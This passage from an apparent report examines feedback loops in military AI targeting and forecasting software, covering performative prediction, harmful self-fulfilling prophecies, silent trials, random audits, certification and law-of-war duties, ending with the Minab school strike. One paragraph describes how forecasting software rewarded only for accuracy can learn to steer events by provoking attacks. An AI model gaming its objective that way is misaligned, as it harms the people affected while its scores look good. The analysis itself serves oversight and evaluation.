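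If users react more sharply to forecasts, retraining may never produce a stable one. For example, if a headquarters cancels every convoy when the forecast chance of ambush is 50 per cent or more, and the enemy ambushes every convoy that travels, no ambushes follow a high forecast. Developers therefore retrain the software to forecast none. The convoys then set out, the enemy attacks them all, and the next version forecasts certain ambush. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which no stable forecast exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee of stability to wider conditions by considering algorithms that learn continuously from incoming data.

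### Stable and wrong

A model can stop changing from one round of retraining to the next and still be wrong, though developers may take its stability as a sign that it is correct. Stability means only that the data produced under the model give no reason to replace it. The cache software can be stable while sending every patrol to A, because none of the resulting data come from B.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares stable models to people whose ideas go unchallenged within their own circle. The paper constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any available model. This can happen when ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β, where retraining is guaranteed to converge, so developers who followed the usual procedure of retraining would reliably arrive at the worst model.

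Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little influence on the data. Miller and colleagues later argued that the limit on the distance between the two models is often too loose to be useful.

Even an optimal model may be a bad one to use, because performative risk measures prediction error, not harm. For example, feedback might make violence more likely in a village. Using numbers that fit an example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper, the chance of an attack is 60 per cent when the forecast is a neutral 50 per cent. Each forecast point above 50 leads to more raids, which raise the chance of an attack by 0.3 of a point. With retraining, the forecast settles at about 64.3 per cent, where it equals the chance of an attack. The software then looks perfectly calibrated, even though reactions to its forecasts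 caused 4.3 of those points.

The forecast with the best expected Brier score is 75 per cent. It exaggerates the danger and prompts additional raids, which raise the chance of an attack to 67.5 per cent. The score still improves, from 0.230 to 0.225, because outcomes are easier to predict the closer they are to certain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which is fitting the world as it is, from steering, which is changing the world to make it easier to predict. A developer who rewarded this software only for accuracy would also reward it for provoking attacks.

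Predictions that people act on can also be calibrated without being useful. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however people respond to them. The same paper gives a case in which such predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes. Forecast probabilities could match how often attacks occur and still not help an operator tell a dangerous village from a safe one.

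*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that feedback loops can reduce bias as well as reinforce it. Hardt also proved that if outcomes depend even slightly on something the model does not influence, such as where caches really are, retraining can recover that underlying pattern, even when the model's own influence is much stronger. For this to work, developers have to penalise extreme predictions in training.

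Hardt's proof requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, which doesn't happen when B gets no patrols. It also requires the recorded outcome to contain some real information. If reviewers approve every label, their approvals only repeat the software's output, so retraining on them cannot reveal the facts.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

Doctors sometimes reserve a burdensome treatment for the patients they expect to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though they benefit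 most from it because fast-growing tumours respond better.

Suppose that half the patients have each type of tumour, and that six-month survival is as follows. The figures are invented.

| Tumour | Survival when everyone is treated | Survival when only slow-growing tumours are treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% |

The policy causes 20 additional deaths within six months for every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours. Yet the model now better distinguishes survivors from patients who died. A common measure of this, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half, rises from 0.60 to 0.70. A hospital that monitored only this measure would conclude that the model was doing well.

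Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not been useful, because it either left their treatment decisions unchanged or changed them only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. If doctors used the predictions to save lives, fewer patients would die than the model predicted, and its calibration would get worse. Worse calibration can therefore be a sign that a model is helping, and a hospital might withdraw the model because of it.

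These formal results cover a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the model added a single yes-or-no feature. Van Amsterdam and colleagues supported them with simulations and used no patient data. Fybish and Susnjak give a starker example of the same mechanism, in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient because a model predicts death.

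A headquarters could make the same mistake by reinforcing only the outposts that software predicts will hold. The others would fall, which would make the forecasts look accurate, and nobody would learn which of them reinforcements could have saved. The result does not apply to identifying vehicles, because the headquarters' decisions do not affect whether a vehicle is a lorry or a launcher.

### What is documented in military use

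There is public evidence of parts of these loops in military systems, but not of a complete loop, in which acting on an output corrupts the data and the corrupted data make later outputs worse. Outsiders seldom know which data a command keeps or uses for retraining.

Some evidence suggests that operators approve recommendations hastily. GZERO Media relays Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target. Nobody has publicly shown that developers used such approvals as training labels.

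There is also evidence that disputed errors can stay unresolved. For example, it is unknown whether any database counts the disputed strike near Barisha as a success. Outside groups also count harm, but their counts are hard to link to the use of particular software. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises figures that Shabibi obtained from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. In the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the following two years it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so these figures cannot be used to check Maven's precision.

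The evidence of adaptation is weaker. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. But soldiers used camouflage long before AI, so this does not show that the camouflage was a response to the software. White (2026), an official at the US Army War College, warns that an enemy could feed false anomalies into predictive systems to provoke a chosen reaction, but gives no example of this happening.

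The near-boarding of the Chinese ship shows only the first step of circular reporting, in which a chatbot's output passed for an ordinary intelligence report. No public account describes software later retrieving that report as confirmation.

The claim that military systems concentrate attention on the places they already watch rests mainly on analogy. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, draw partly on the way online marketing learns from users' clicks to imagine a system that repeatedly flags people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood and comes to treat all similar people as threats. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that commanders may judge the effects of their actions through the same data systems that informed those actions, and so rely on "recursively validated data", but they do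 not describe a particular case either. The analogy with policing is still good wherever an army retrains a system on what its own patrols find, because the mathematics depends on how the data arise, not on who collects them.

The school struck in Minab was still on record as a naval facility, but there is no evidence that earlier AI recommendations had produced that error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times investigation that attributes it to a correction that never reached the official target database. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool that was not connected to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

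## Judging a system whose use changes its data

Suppose software warns an outpost on 100 nights that an attack is likely. On nights like these, attackers come 60 per cent of the time if nobody reinforces the post and 10 per cent if the commander does. The commander reinforces it every time, and the attackers come on ten nights. The log shows ten correct warnings and 90 false alarms.

Whether that is a bad result depends on what the commander wanted the software to forecast. The correct forecast was a 60 per cent chance of an attack if the commander did nothing, and a 10 per cent chance if the commander sent reinforcements. A medic planning for casualties would use the forecast that accounts for the commander's response. To decide whether to send troops, the commander needs the difference between the two forecasts, which is the 50 percentage points by which reinforcement lowered the chance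 of an attack.

An accuracy score computed from the log measures only how well a forecast answers the medic's question. Over the 100 nights, a steady forecast of 60 per cent has a Brier score of 0.34, and a steady forecast of 10 per cent has a score of 0.09 (lower is better). Developers who go by this score will replace the first forecast with the second. If the commander then reads "10 per cent" and keeps the troops in barracks, attackers will come on about 60 of the next 100 nights.

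*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the same confusion in courts, hospitals and welfare offices. Most predictive tools there learn from records that mix cases where officials acted with cases where they did not. If commanders had reinforced the outpost on half the nights in the training records, the software would estimate the danger at about 35 per cent, which is wrong both with and without the extra troops.

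A correct forecast of the danger if no one acts can still lead an operator to send help to the wrong place. Suppose a hilltop post is attacked on 80 per cent of nights, and reinforcements would lower that only to 70 per cent because the attackers fire from across the valley. An operator who ranks posts by danger would send the troops there, preventing ten attacks in 100 nights. The same troops would prevent 50 at the outpost. Liu and colleagues accept that an organisation may have good reasons to help those in most danger first, but they want it to choose that aim openly.

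Acting on an identification cannot make it true or false, so the difficulty in judging identifications is learning the truth about enough cases, including those nobody acted on.

### Running the system unseen

Hospitals sometimes run new software on real patients while hiding its output from the doctors treating them. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues did this in *The silent trial* (2022) with a program that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and estimates whether a blockage will need surgery. In development it had scored 0.90, meaning it ranked an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one 90 per cent of the time. In the trial, from August to December 2020, the score fell to 0.50, no better than chance. At its set threshold the program flagged all 523 kidneys, including 387 with no obstruction.

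The new patients were younger than those in the training data, but most of the failure occurred because the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the score rose to about 0.85. A retrained version reached 0.91 on a further group of patients but still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys. The doctors had treated every infant without seeing the faulty output.

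An army could run a silent trial of a new launcher detector, operating it for a month beside the analysts who already do the work without letting anyone act on its output. The detector could not influence the outcomes, so they would be a fair test of it in that respect. But existing practice would still determine which outcomes anyone learned. If no patrol ever searches district B, a silent trial of software that predicts arms caches will not reveal what is hidden there. It also will not show how operators would use the output or how an enemy would respond. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends silent trials as a step towards measuring whether a system improves patients' outcomes, which is a separate question from whether its predictions are accurate.

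The result also applies to only one version of the software. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that suppliers of language models release new versions while users change their prompts and documents. It suggests recording outputs without acting on them at first for high-risk uses, and a limited release with stopping conditions set in advance where outputs directly influence users. A month of recording outputs without acting on them would take up all of the 30 days within which the Pentagon wants new models in service.

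Medicine has no formal guidance for silent trials, and researchers describe and report them in widely different ways, according to a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write that guidance, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. For now, a supplier's assurance that a system passed a silent trial means little without details of how long the trial ran, which cases it covered, and who established the right answers.

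### Checks while the system is in use

Even after operators have access to a system's output, a unit can record their judgments before showing it to them. Suppose an analyst examines 200 pictures without the system's boxes and marks 30 launchers. The boxes then appear, and she confirms 45. Later checks of the additional 15 might show that the boxes led her to add ten real launchers and five decoys. A log of her final answers would show only the 45 confirmations.

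This takes time, so a unit might do it for one picture in 20, chosen at random. It also becomes less informative over time. An analyst who has worked with the software for a year may have learned to see launchers where the software marks them, and one who knows that the software will show a box may look less carefully.

Planted cases, which can measure how many errors a reviewer catches, can also test the software and its operators together. Suppose testers draw 60 pictures of real launchers each month from a sealed collection and slip them into the queue. The operators, using the software, find 54 in March and 42 in April. Since the pictures come from the same collection, changes in the weather or the enemy's behavior can't explain the fall, and the command should look for a change in the software or the staff. But the collection contains only the kinds of concealment that testers thought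 of. Someone also has to remove the planted pictures from the live record so that nobody later counts them as new sightings.

To find out how many launchers the team is missing now, the unit has to examine real cases that the software did not flag. Suppose there are 2,000 such cases this month. Analysts check 100 chosen at random and find four launchers. That is 4 per cent, so the best estimate for all 2,000 cases is about 80 launchers.

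The estimate of 80 missed launchers is rough, because another 100 cases might easily have contained two launchers or seven. With 95 per cent confidence, the true share lies between about 1 and 10 per cent, or between about 20 and 200 missed launchers. If the software correctly flagged 200 launchers in the same month, it found about 71 per cent of the total, but the figure could be anywhere from 50 to 91 per cent. Checking 400 cases and finding 16 launchers would give the same estimate with a narrower range, from about 50 to 125. Even if the first 100 checks had found nothing, there could still be about 60 launchers among the 2,000 cases.

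The unit has to choose the cases at random. If analysts pick the ones that look suspicious, they will find more launchers than a random sample contains, and the calculation will overstate the total. Random checks can also break the loop in which software sends every patrol to district A because that is where patrols find caches. Suppose the headquarters always sends two of its 20 daily patrols to district B. If each has a one in ten chance of finding a cache there, 60 patrols over a month should find about six, and the chance that they find none is about 0.2 per cent.

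A random sample is only as reliable as the checkers' answers, so the checkers too need evidence beyond what the software used. Anyone who investigates a strike should also have taken no part in it.

Suppose a command has counted 30 errors in 500 strikes, a precision of 94 per cent. Independent investigators choose 50 of the strikes at random and try to establish what each one hit. They find 15 wrong targets and 25 right ones, and cannot settle the other ten. The error rate in the sample is therefore between 30 and 50 per cent. Even allowing for sampling error, the rate across all 500 strikes is probably no lower than 18 per cent, three times what the command recorded. Counting the ten unsettled strikes as successes would hide part of the problem. In a war many cases may stay unsettled, because investigators cannot reach the site or because the only evidence about a dead man is the file that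 led to the strike.

Finally, developers can keep labels that came from the software out of its training data. They need to record who or what established each label, and whether that person had already seen the software's output. A finding from an independent investigation would then count as proof of a launcher, but an analyst's click on "confirm" would not. This method cannot clean an old archive that has no such records, and it may leave few labels. It can also miss indirect influence, such as when an analyst labels a house from memory after reading a machine-written summary about it.

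### Correcting for the system's influence

A record should keep the system's outputs, but outside the column for facts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows why it also needs the forecast that people saw. Suppose that each additional percentage point in a forecast raises the chance of the event by half a point. If a new version's forecast for a village is 20 points higher than the old version's, a model fitted to data from the old version will be wrong by ten points there. Nobody can correct this error without knowing what the old version forecast.

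Even analysts who have the forecasts may be unable to tell how they affected events. When a program always gives the same output for the same data, analysts can't compare identical cases that received different forecasts. If villages with high forecasts suffer more attacks, the reason could be the forecasts or the facts they were based on. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that these two effects can't be separated in general, but can be under certain conditions, such as when the outputs contain some randomness or fall into a few categories.

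*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) compares patients on either side of a threshold. Analysts could do the same with outposts that get a warning when their risk score passes 0.5. Posts scored 0.49 and 0.51 probably face much the same danger, but only the second gets a warning, so a difference in their attack rates is probably due to the warning. If developers have updated the model, analysts compare posts that both versions would score alike. The design assumes that nobody can alter the inputs to influence the result, and this is a poor assumption when an enemy knows what triggers a warning. The design also gives little information about posts far from the threshold.

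In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) use records of the actions people took to calculate what would happen with a system from outcomes observed only without it, or the reverse. They treat the two situations as separate domains, meaning sources of data that follow partly different rules. They prove that the case data and outcomes alone are not enough for this calculation without further assumptions. It becomes possible if the record also contains whatever connects the system's output to the outcome, which is usually the action.

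Return to the outpost, but suppose that troops were available on only 90 of the 100 nights. Attackers came on nine of those 90 nights and on six of the other ten, so on 15 in all. Each evening, before seeing the warning, the duty officer also wrote down whether he would have reinforced the post that night. He would have done so on 20 nights. The chance of an attack if he had never seen the warnings is then

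0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%

Without the software, attackers would have come on about 50 nights instead of 15. Boeken and colleagues call this difference the deployment effect, which here is a reduction of 35 percentage points. The calculation also corrects the training data. If developers retrain on the raw log, the next version will estimate the danger at 15 per cent, when it is 50 per cent under the officer's ordinary practice.

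The answer depends on three assumptions. First, the warning must affect the outcome only through the recorded action, so if it also makes the sentries more alert, the log has to include that. Second, the log must include anything that influenced both the decision and the danger. If the officer did not reinforce the post on ten nights because a scout had reported a quiet valley, those nights were safer than the rest, and 60 per cent is too low for the others. Third, both actions must have been taken in similar cases. When the commander reinforced the post on all 100 nights, the log contained no information about what happens without reinforcement, and no calculation could supply it. The small number of nights also makes the estimate uncertain. Six attacks in ten nights are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent, so the estimate of 50 could be anything from about 23 to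 72.

Boeken and colleagues tested the method on simulated cases, about half of which ended badly before anyone used the system. The system then warned of every case whose risk exceeded 50%, people acted on the warnings, and the share of bad outcomes fell to about 3%. A model retrained on these results without correction estimated little risk, so the warnings stopped and the bad outcomes returned. The method estimated that deploying the first model would lower the share of bad outcomes by 47 percentage points and that switching to the retrained model would raise it by the same amount. It produced both estimates before anyone deployed either model, when a command would need them. To get such estimates before deployment, a unit could show the warning to one officer and record what he would do, while another officer who has not seen it makes the real decision.

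Frequent updates create a further problem, because the organisation may want to use a different version from the one tested in a trial. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) estimates limits for the effect of the untested version. It assumes that people rely more on a more accurate model, which increases both the benefit of its correct outputs and the harm from its mistakes.

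### Choosing an action instead of a forecast

Kim and Perdomo propose predicting the outcome of each possible decision and then choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss. In the example below, an attack counts as a loss of ten units.

| Response | Chance of attack | Cost of response | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 | 6.0 |
| Alert the sentries | 35% | 1 | 4.5 |
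| Reinforce the post | 10% | 3 | 4.0 |

Reinforcing is best here. If another commander has fewer troops, so that sending them counts as a loss of five units, the total for reinforcing rises to 6.0 and alerting the sentries becomes the better choice. Both commanders can use the same predictions. Kim and Perdomo proved that a single predictor can support nearly optimal decisions for many objectives, even conflicting ones. The software is also no longer marked wrong after a successful defence, because it never forecast an attack on a reinforced post.

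Kim and Perdomo need data with randomly assigned decisions to learn such a predictor. They also do not consider people who change their appearance or behaviour to get a different decision. In a war, attackers who find one post reinforced may go to the next. The predictor would record a success at the first post and might miss the resulting attack on the second.

### What an army may randomise

Randomised experiments would settle many of these questions, but Boeken and colleagues note that they are often neither desirable nor ethical in high-stakes settings. An army cannot choose at random whom to kill, and it should not withhold warnings from soldiers to see how many die. It can still randomise where a spare drone looks or which proposals get an additional review.

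Suppose a command has 400 proposals for planned strikes. All go through the usual review, and half, chosen at random, also go to a second reviewer with separate evidence. The command withdraws 12 of the 200 proposals that had one review and 30 of the 200 that had two. It can then watch the withdrawn targets to learn how many were mistakes. Nobody loses protection in this trial. Once the benefit is clear, the command should end the trial and extend the second review to every proposal.

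Experiments of this kind test the software's users as well as the software. Liu and colleagues mention a trial that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers to training programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. Testing the tool's accuracy would not have revealed this.

Surveillance can also do harm, so a random audit should use the least intrusive check that can give a clear answer. A second look from the air may be acceptable where a raid on a randomly chosen house would not be.

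The ethical ban on random strikes limits what anyone can learn about the benefits of striking. If an army strikes every person above some score, it leaves no comparable people from whom to estimate what the dead would have done. Strikes cancelled because of bad weather may allow a few comparisons. But the ban is little excuse for not measuring mistakes, because a strike does not change whether the person killed was a fighter, and investigators can look into that without an experiment.

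### The same feedback and adaptive fit

Pfaff would judge a human-machine team partly by its adaptive fit, which includes how well it learns from outcomes. At the outpost, a team could score highly on this and still become worse. Staff who learned from the log would see that nine in ten warnings had been false, lower the forecast and stop sending troops. The outpost would stay safe if they ignored the log and kept sending them.

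Pfaff expects assessments to improve over many cycles. More cycles reduce the effect of chance, but 1,000 reinforced nights would mislead the staff in the same way as 100 and leave them more confident. In the shorter commentary, Pfaff wants commanders to use the trend in fit scores to notice when the team's understanding no longer matches its environment. The trend may not reveal that mismatch if the team's actions shaped the outcomes staff use for scoring.

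Staff could avoid much of this by scoring adaptation only on evidence from planted cases, random audits and independent investigations. For example, they might measure how soon the team changes its search after an audit finds launchers it had missed. This would fit within Pfaff's framework, under which operators, developers and institutional authorities should recalibrate the system together. Staff should also consider second-order consequences under the framework, which might lead someone to ask why so many warnings come to nothing.

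### Questions for the people who run the system

Operators can seldom order these checks themselves, but they or their commander can ask about them.

| Question | If nobody can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the forecast assume that we act on it? | Do not use the number to decide whether to act. |
| Did this version run unseen on cases like ours? | Treat it as new software, whatever the last version achieved. |
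| What do analysts conclude before they see the output? | Do not count their agreement as a second opinion. |
| How many planted cases did the team catch last month? | Assume that review may catch few errors. |
| What did the last random check of unflagged cases find? | Do not take an empty map to mean that an area is safe. |
| Who decides whether a strike hit the right target, and did they take part in it? | Disregard the reported success rate. |
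| Which training labels came from earlier outputs or approvals? | Do not take higher confidence after retraining as a sign of improvement. |

Software may be right even when a question about it goes unanswered, but the missing answer rules out relying on it for some decisions. An operator who cannot learn how many launchers the software misses can still use its flags to aim a camera, because a wasted look does little harm. She should not rely on an absence of flags to send a convoy down a road. If nobody can say how the command established the software's success rate, that rate cannot help justify a strike. The strike then needs separate evidence about the target, and without it she should hold back. A crew with a missile one minute away has no time to ask these questions, so its commander has to get the answers before the crew switches the system on.

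## Assurance from institutions and the duties set by law

Most operators cannot run a silent trial or audit a training set, so they usually take someone's word that a system works. Philosophers call such evidence testimony. David Hume thought people should believe a witness only if experience shows that such witnesses tend to be right. Thomas Reid thought people may believe what others tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. Reid's rule is fine for asking a stranger the time, but Hume's is safer in a targeting cell, because the person giving the assurance may want the system approved and a mistake would harm people outside the cell.

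### When another person's word is enough

An operator can reasonably rely on an assurance if the person giving it is competent to judge the system, independent of those who gain from its approval, informed about this version and this use, and willing to report bad news. One person rarely meets all four conditions. A supplier's engineers know the software best, but their employer wants to sell it. A commander may be honest and careful but know only what was in the supplier's briefing. A government test office may be competent and independent, but its report on testing a launcher detector in the desert is little help to an operator using a later version in snow.

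How far an operator can rely on a test office's certificate depends heavily on the office's willingness to report bad news. Suppose half the systems that reach a test office are good enough for their intended use. One office passes 90 per cent of the good systems and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 200 systems it passes 90 good and 10 bad, so a system it certifies has a 90 per cent chance of being good. Another office, under pressure to meet a deadline, passes 98 per cent of the good systems and 80 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 200 it passes 98 good and 80 bad, so a system it certifies has about a 55 per cent chance of being good, compared with 50 per cent before testing.

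A certificate from a strict testing office could look identical to one from a lax office. An operator can't see the offices' pass rates, but a commander can ask how many systems an office has rejected or restricted. A low number doesn't prove that the office is lax, since developers may withdraw weak systems before the test. Still, an office that has never rejected or restricted a system hasn't shown that it is willing to. A tester who volunteers a gap in the testing, such as that nobody has tried the system in snow, shows at least some willingness to report bad news.

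### What American institutions can vouch for

The best-known American rule in this area is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and adequate training. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons both before development and before fielding.

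The directive is about weapons, though. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds potential targets and points them out to an operator, so a detector built into an air-defence battery comes under its testing rules. A separate program that reads intelligence and recommends targets for any aircraft in the theatre is not obviously part of a weapon. Maven is a borderline case, because an officer can order an attack from the same screen that shows the targets. A chatbot that summarises intercepts is almost certainly outside the directive. An operator of decision-support software should therefore not assume that anyone has tested it under these rules.

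The Pentagon also issued a memo on AI in general in 2021. Its six tenets of responsible AI stress oversight, verification and monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's work on responsible AI on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, as saying that the tenets are "a memo" and not an instruction.

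The GAO surveyed officials working on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools to identify targets and improve tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four of the 10 said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so these figures are not a reliable estimate for all the projects. They still matter to an individual operator, because an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system cannot vouch for its accuracy six months after delivery.

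The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is responsible for spreading good practice, is also understaffed. By February 2026 it had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. A working council that brings together the department's components did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four components told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. The GAO recommended addressing the staff shortage and giving the council a formal charter. The department agreed with both recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, though officials had said they were unlikely to fill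 the posts during a reorganisation.

These findings about staff and procedures don't show that any particular system is inaccurate, and a well-run project could produce a sound one without the division's help. But the problems they describe make it harder for an operator to find someone who meets the four conditions. The division belongs to the same office that is supposed to speed up the adoption of AI, so it isn't fully independent. The GAO is independent, but it did not test any version of a system that an operator uses. Inspectors general could investigate complaints from inside the department, but *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration has fired a number of them across the government.

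### Certificates for software that changes

A certificate covers only the version of the software that was tested. The CSET researchers therefore recommend that armed forces certify decision-support systems repeatedly and keep records of incidents. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires the weapons it covers to be retested after changes, including changes that come from machine learning.

Testers have to check an updated model for new mistakes as well as for a better average. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 images, 50 of which show buses. The old model makes 50 errors, one of which is mistaking a bus for a launcher. The new model makes only 30 errors, but ten of them are on buses. Accuracy has risen from 95 to 97 per cent overall but fallen from 98 to 80 per cent on buses. A tester who reported only the average would be recommending an upgrade that puts more bus passengers at risk.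 The new certificate should list the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

A certificate can go out of date when the supplier replaces the model, or when a unit lowers the threshold for a flag, moves to another theatre or connects a new database. Small changes may need only a few hours of retesting. A new language model needs much more, and the Pentagon's aim of fielding such models within 30 days of their release leaves little time for it. A command could keep using the old version for consequential tasks until testing of the new one is finished. It would forgo some capability for a few weeks, and an army that is losing to a better-equipped enemy might reasonably accept the risk of using the new version sooner.

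Incident records let people vouch for a system based on how it has performed in use. The record has to include near misses and also the number of uses, because ten incidents in 1,000 uses are far more worrying than ten in 100,000. An empty record can mean either that nothing has gone wrong or that people are afraid to report it. If a shared log had described the earlier errors that CNN's sources mentioned, the officials who planned to board the Chinese ship would have had a reason to ask how the report was produced.

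### Duties before an attack

Operators have legal duties of their own even when a system is well certified. The main treaty rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it, but the United States accepts that customary law binds it to many similar rules.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. States generally understand "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A crew facing a missile a minute away can do little more than send an electronic challenge, while a staff that has had a building on file for years can look at a recent picture of it.

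The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. They must also presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. American lawyers long disputed that customary law contained such a presumption. But in 2023 the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

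Neither text defines how much doubt triggers the presumption. Because no identification is certain, many lawyers interpret the rule as referring to doubt that would make a reasonable commander hesitate. The presumption still puts the burden on the operator to have some reason to think that a building is military. The absence of a school from the database does not meet that burden.

The rule of proportionality applies even if the target is certainly military. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Software can help estimate the harm, for instance by counting phones in the area, although this would miss most of the pupils in a primary school. The software cannot determine how many deaths would be excessive for destroying a radar.

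Courts judge these decisions by the information the commander had at the time. The standard goes back to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated across northern Norway in 1944. He feared that Soviet troops would pursue him, so he ordered his men to remove the population of Finnmark and destroy the buildings, but the pursuit never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg found that the destruction had not been necessary, but acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have concluded that it was, given the situation as it appeared to him. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes, including reprisal killings of civilians.

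A commander's sincerity is not enough, and the Nuremberg judges also expected him to weigh the relevant factors before deciding. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Under that test, not knowing how old an image is does not excuse an officer who had its date on the screen and never looked at it.

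### Whether an output can count as verification

Lawyers disagree about whether a system's output can satisfy the duty to verify. Supporters point out that the law prescribes no method and that commanders have always acted on reports they could not check personally. They argue that it would be odd to accept an analyst's report but reject the output of a detector with a better record. Opponents reply that the duty falls on people, who must reach their own judgement, and that a commander who only repeats the software's recommendation has not verified anything.

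Specifying what the output is evidence for resolves part of this dispute. A system that proposes a target cannot also verify it, just as an informant cannot corroborate his own story. Verification can come from a second system that uses a different sensor and does not make the same mistakes. Even then, the two systems' agreement that a building stands at certain coordinates is not evidence of who uses it.

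People still disagree about whether a lack of time can excuse less verification. An officer could argue that nobody could practically look closely at each of 1,000 targets in a day. Critics would answer that the attacker chose the number. The critics have the better argument where the attack is planned, because otherwise a commander could shrink the duty to verify just by ordering more strikes. But their argument is not decisive in every case, because military considerations count towards what is feasible, and a slower opening attack might give the enemy time to fire first.

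The same duty could also require a commander to use AI. If software catches errors that people miss, doing everything feasible may include running it. Lawyers have had a similar argument about precision-guided weapons. States generally deny that they must buy such weapons or use them every time, but a commander who has one ready and could use it to spare civilians without giving up much will struggle to justify an unguided bomb. By analogy, a commander would have to use an AI system if it were available, demonstrably better at the task, and quick and easy enough to use.

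The difficult condition is "demonstrably", which few systems meet for anything beyond identification. The case for compulsory use is strongest for software that searches for evidence against a strike. If a program searches recent images for playgrounds, nine in ten of its alerts could be false and it would still be worth running before a planned attack, because each false alarm takes an analyst only a few minutes to check. An obligation to accept the targets that software proposes would need far better evidence, which no one has produced.

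### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, at least two missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first put the death toll at 168, and the local prosecutor reduced it to 156 in April. The school had begun sending pupils home because of the war, and many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect their children.

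The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American database still classified the site as military. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) bases its account of what went wrong on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described an accumulation of small failures. Planners had to find targets quickly for an overwhelming first assault, the Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

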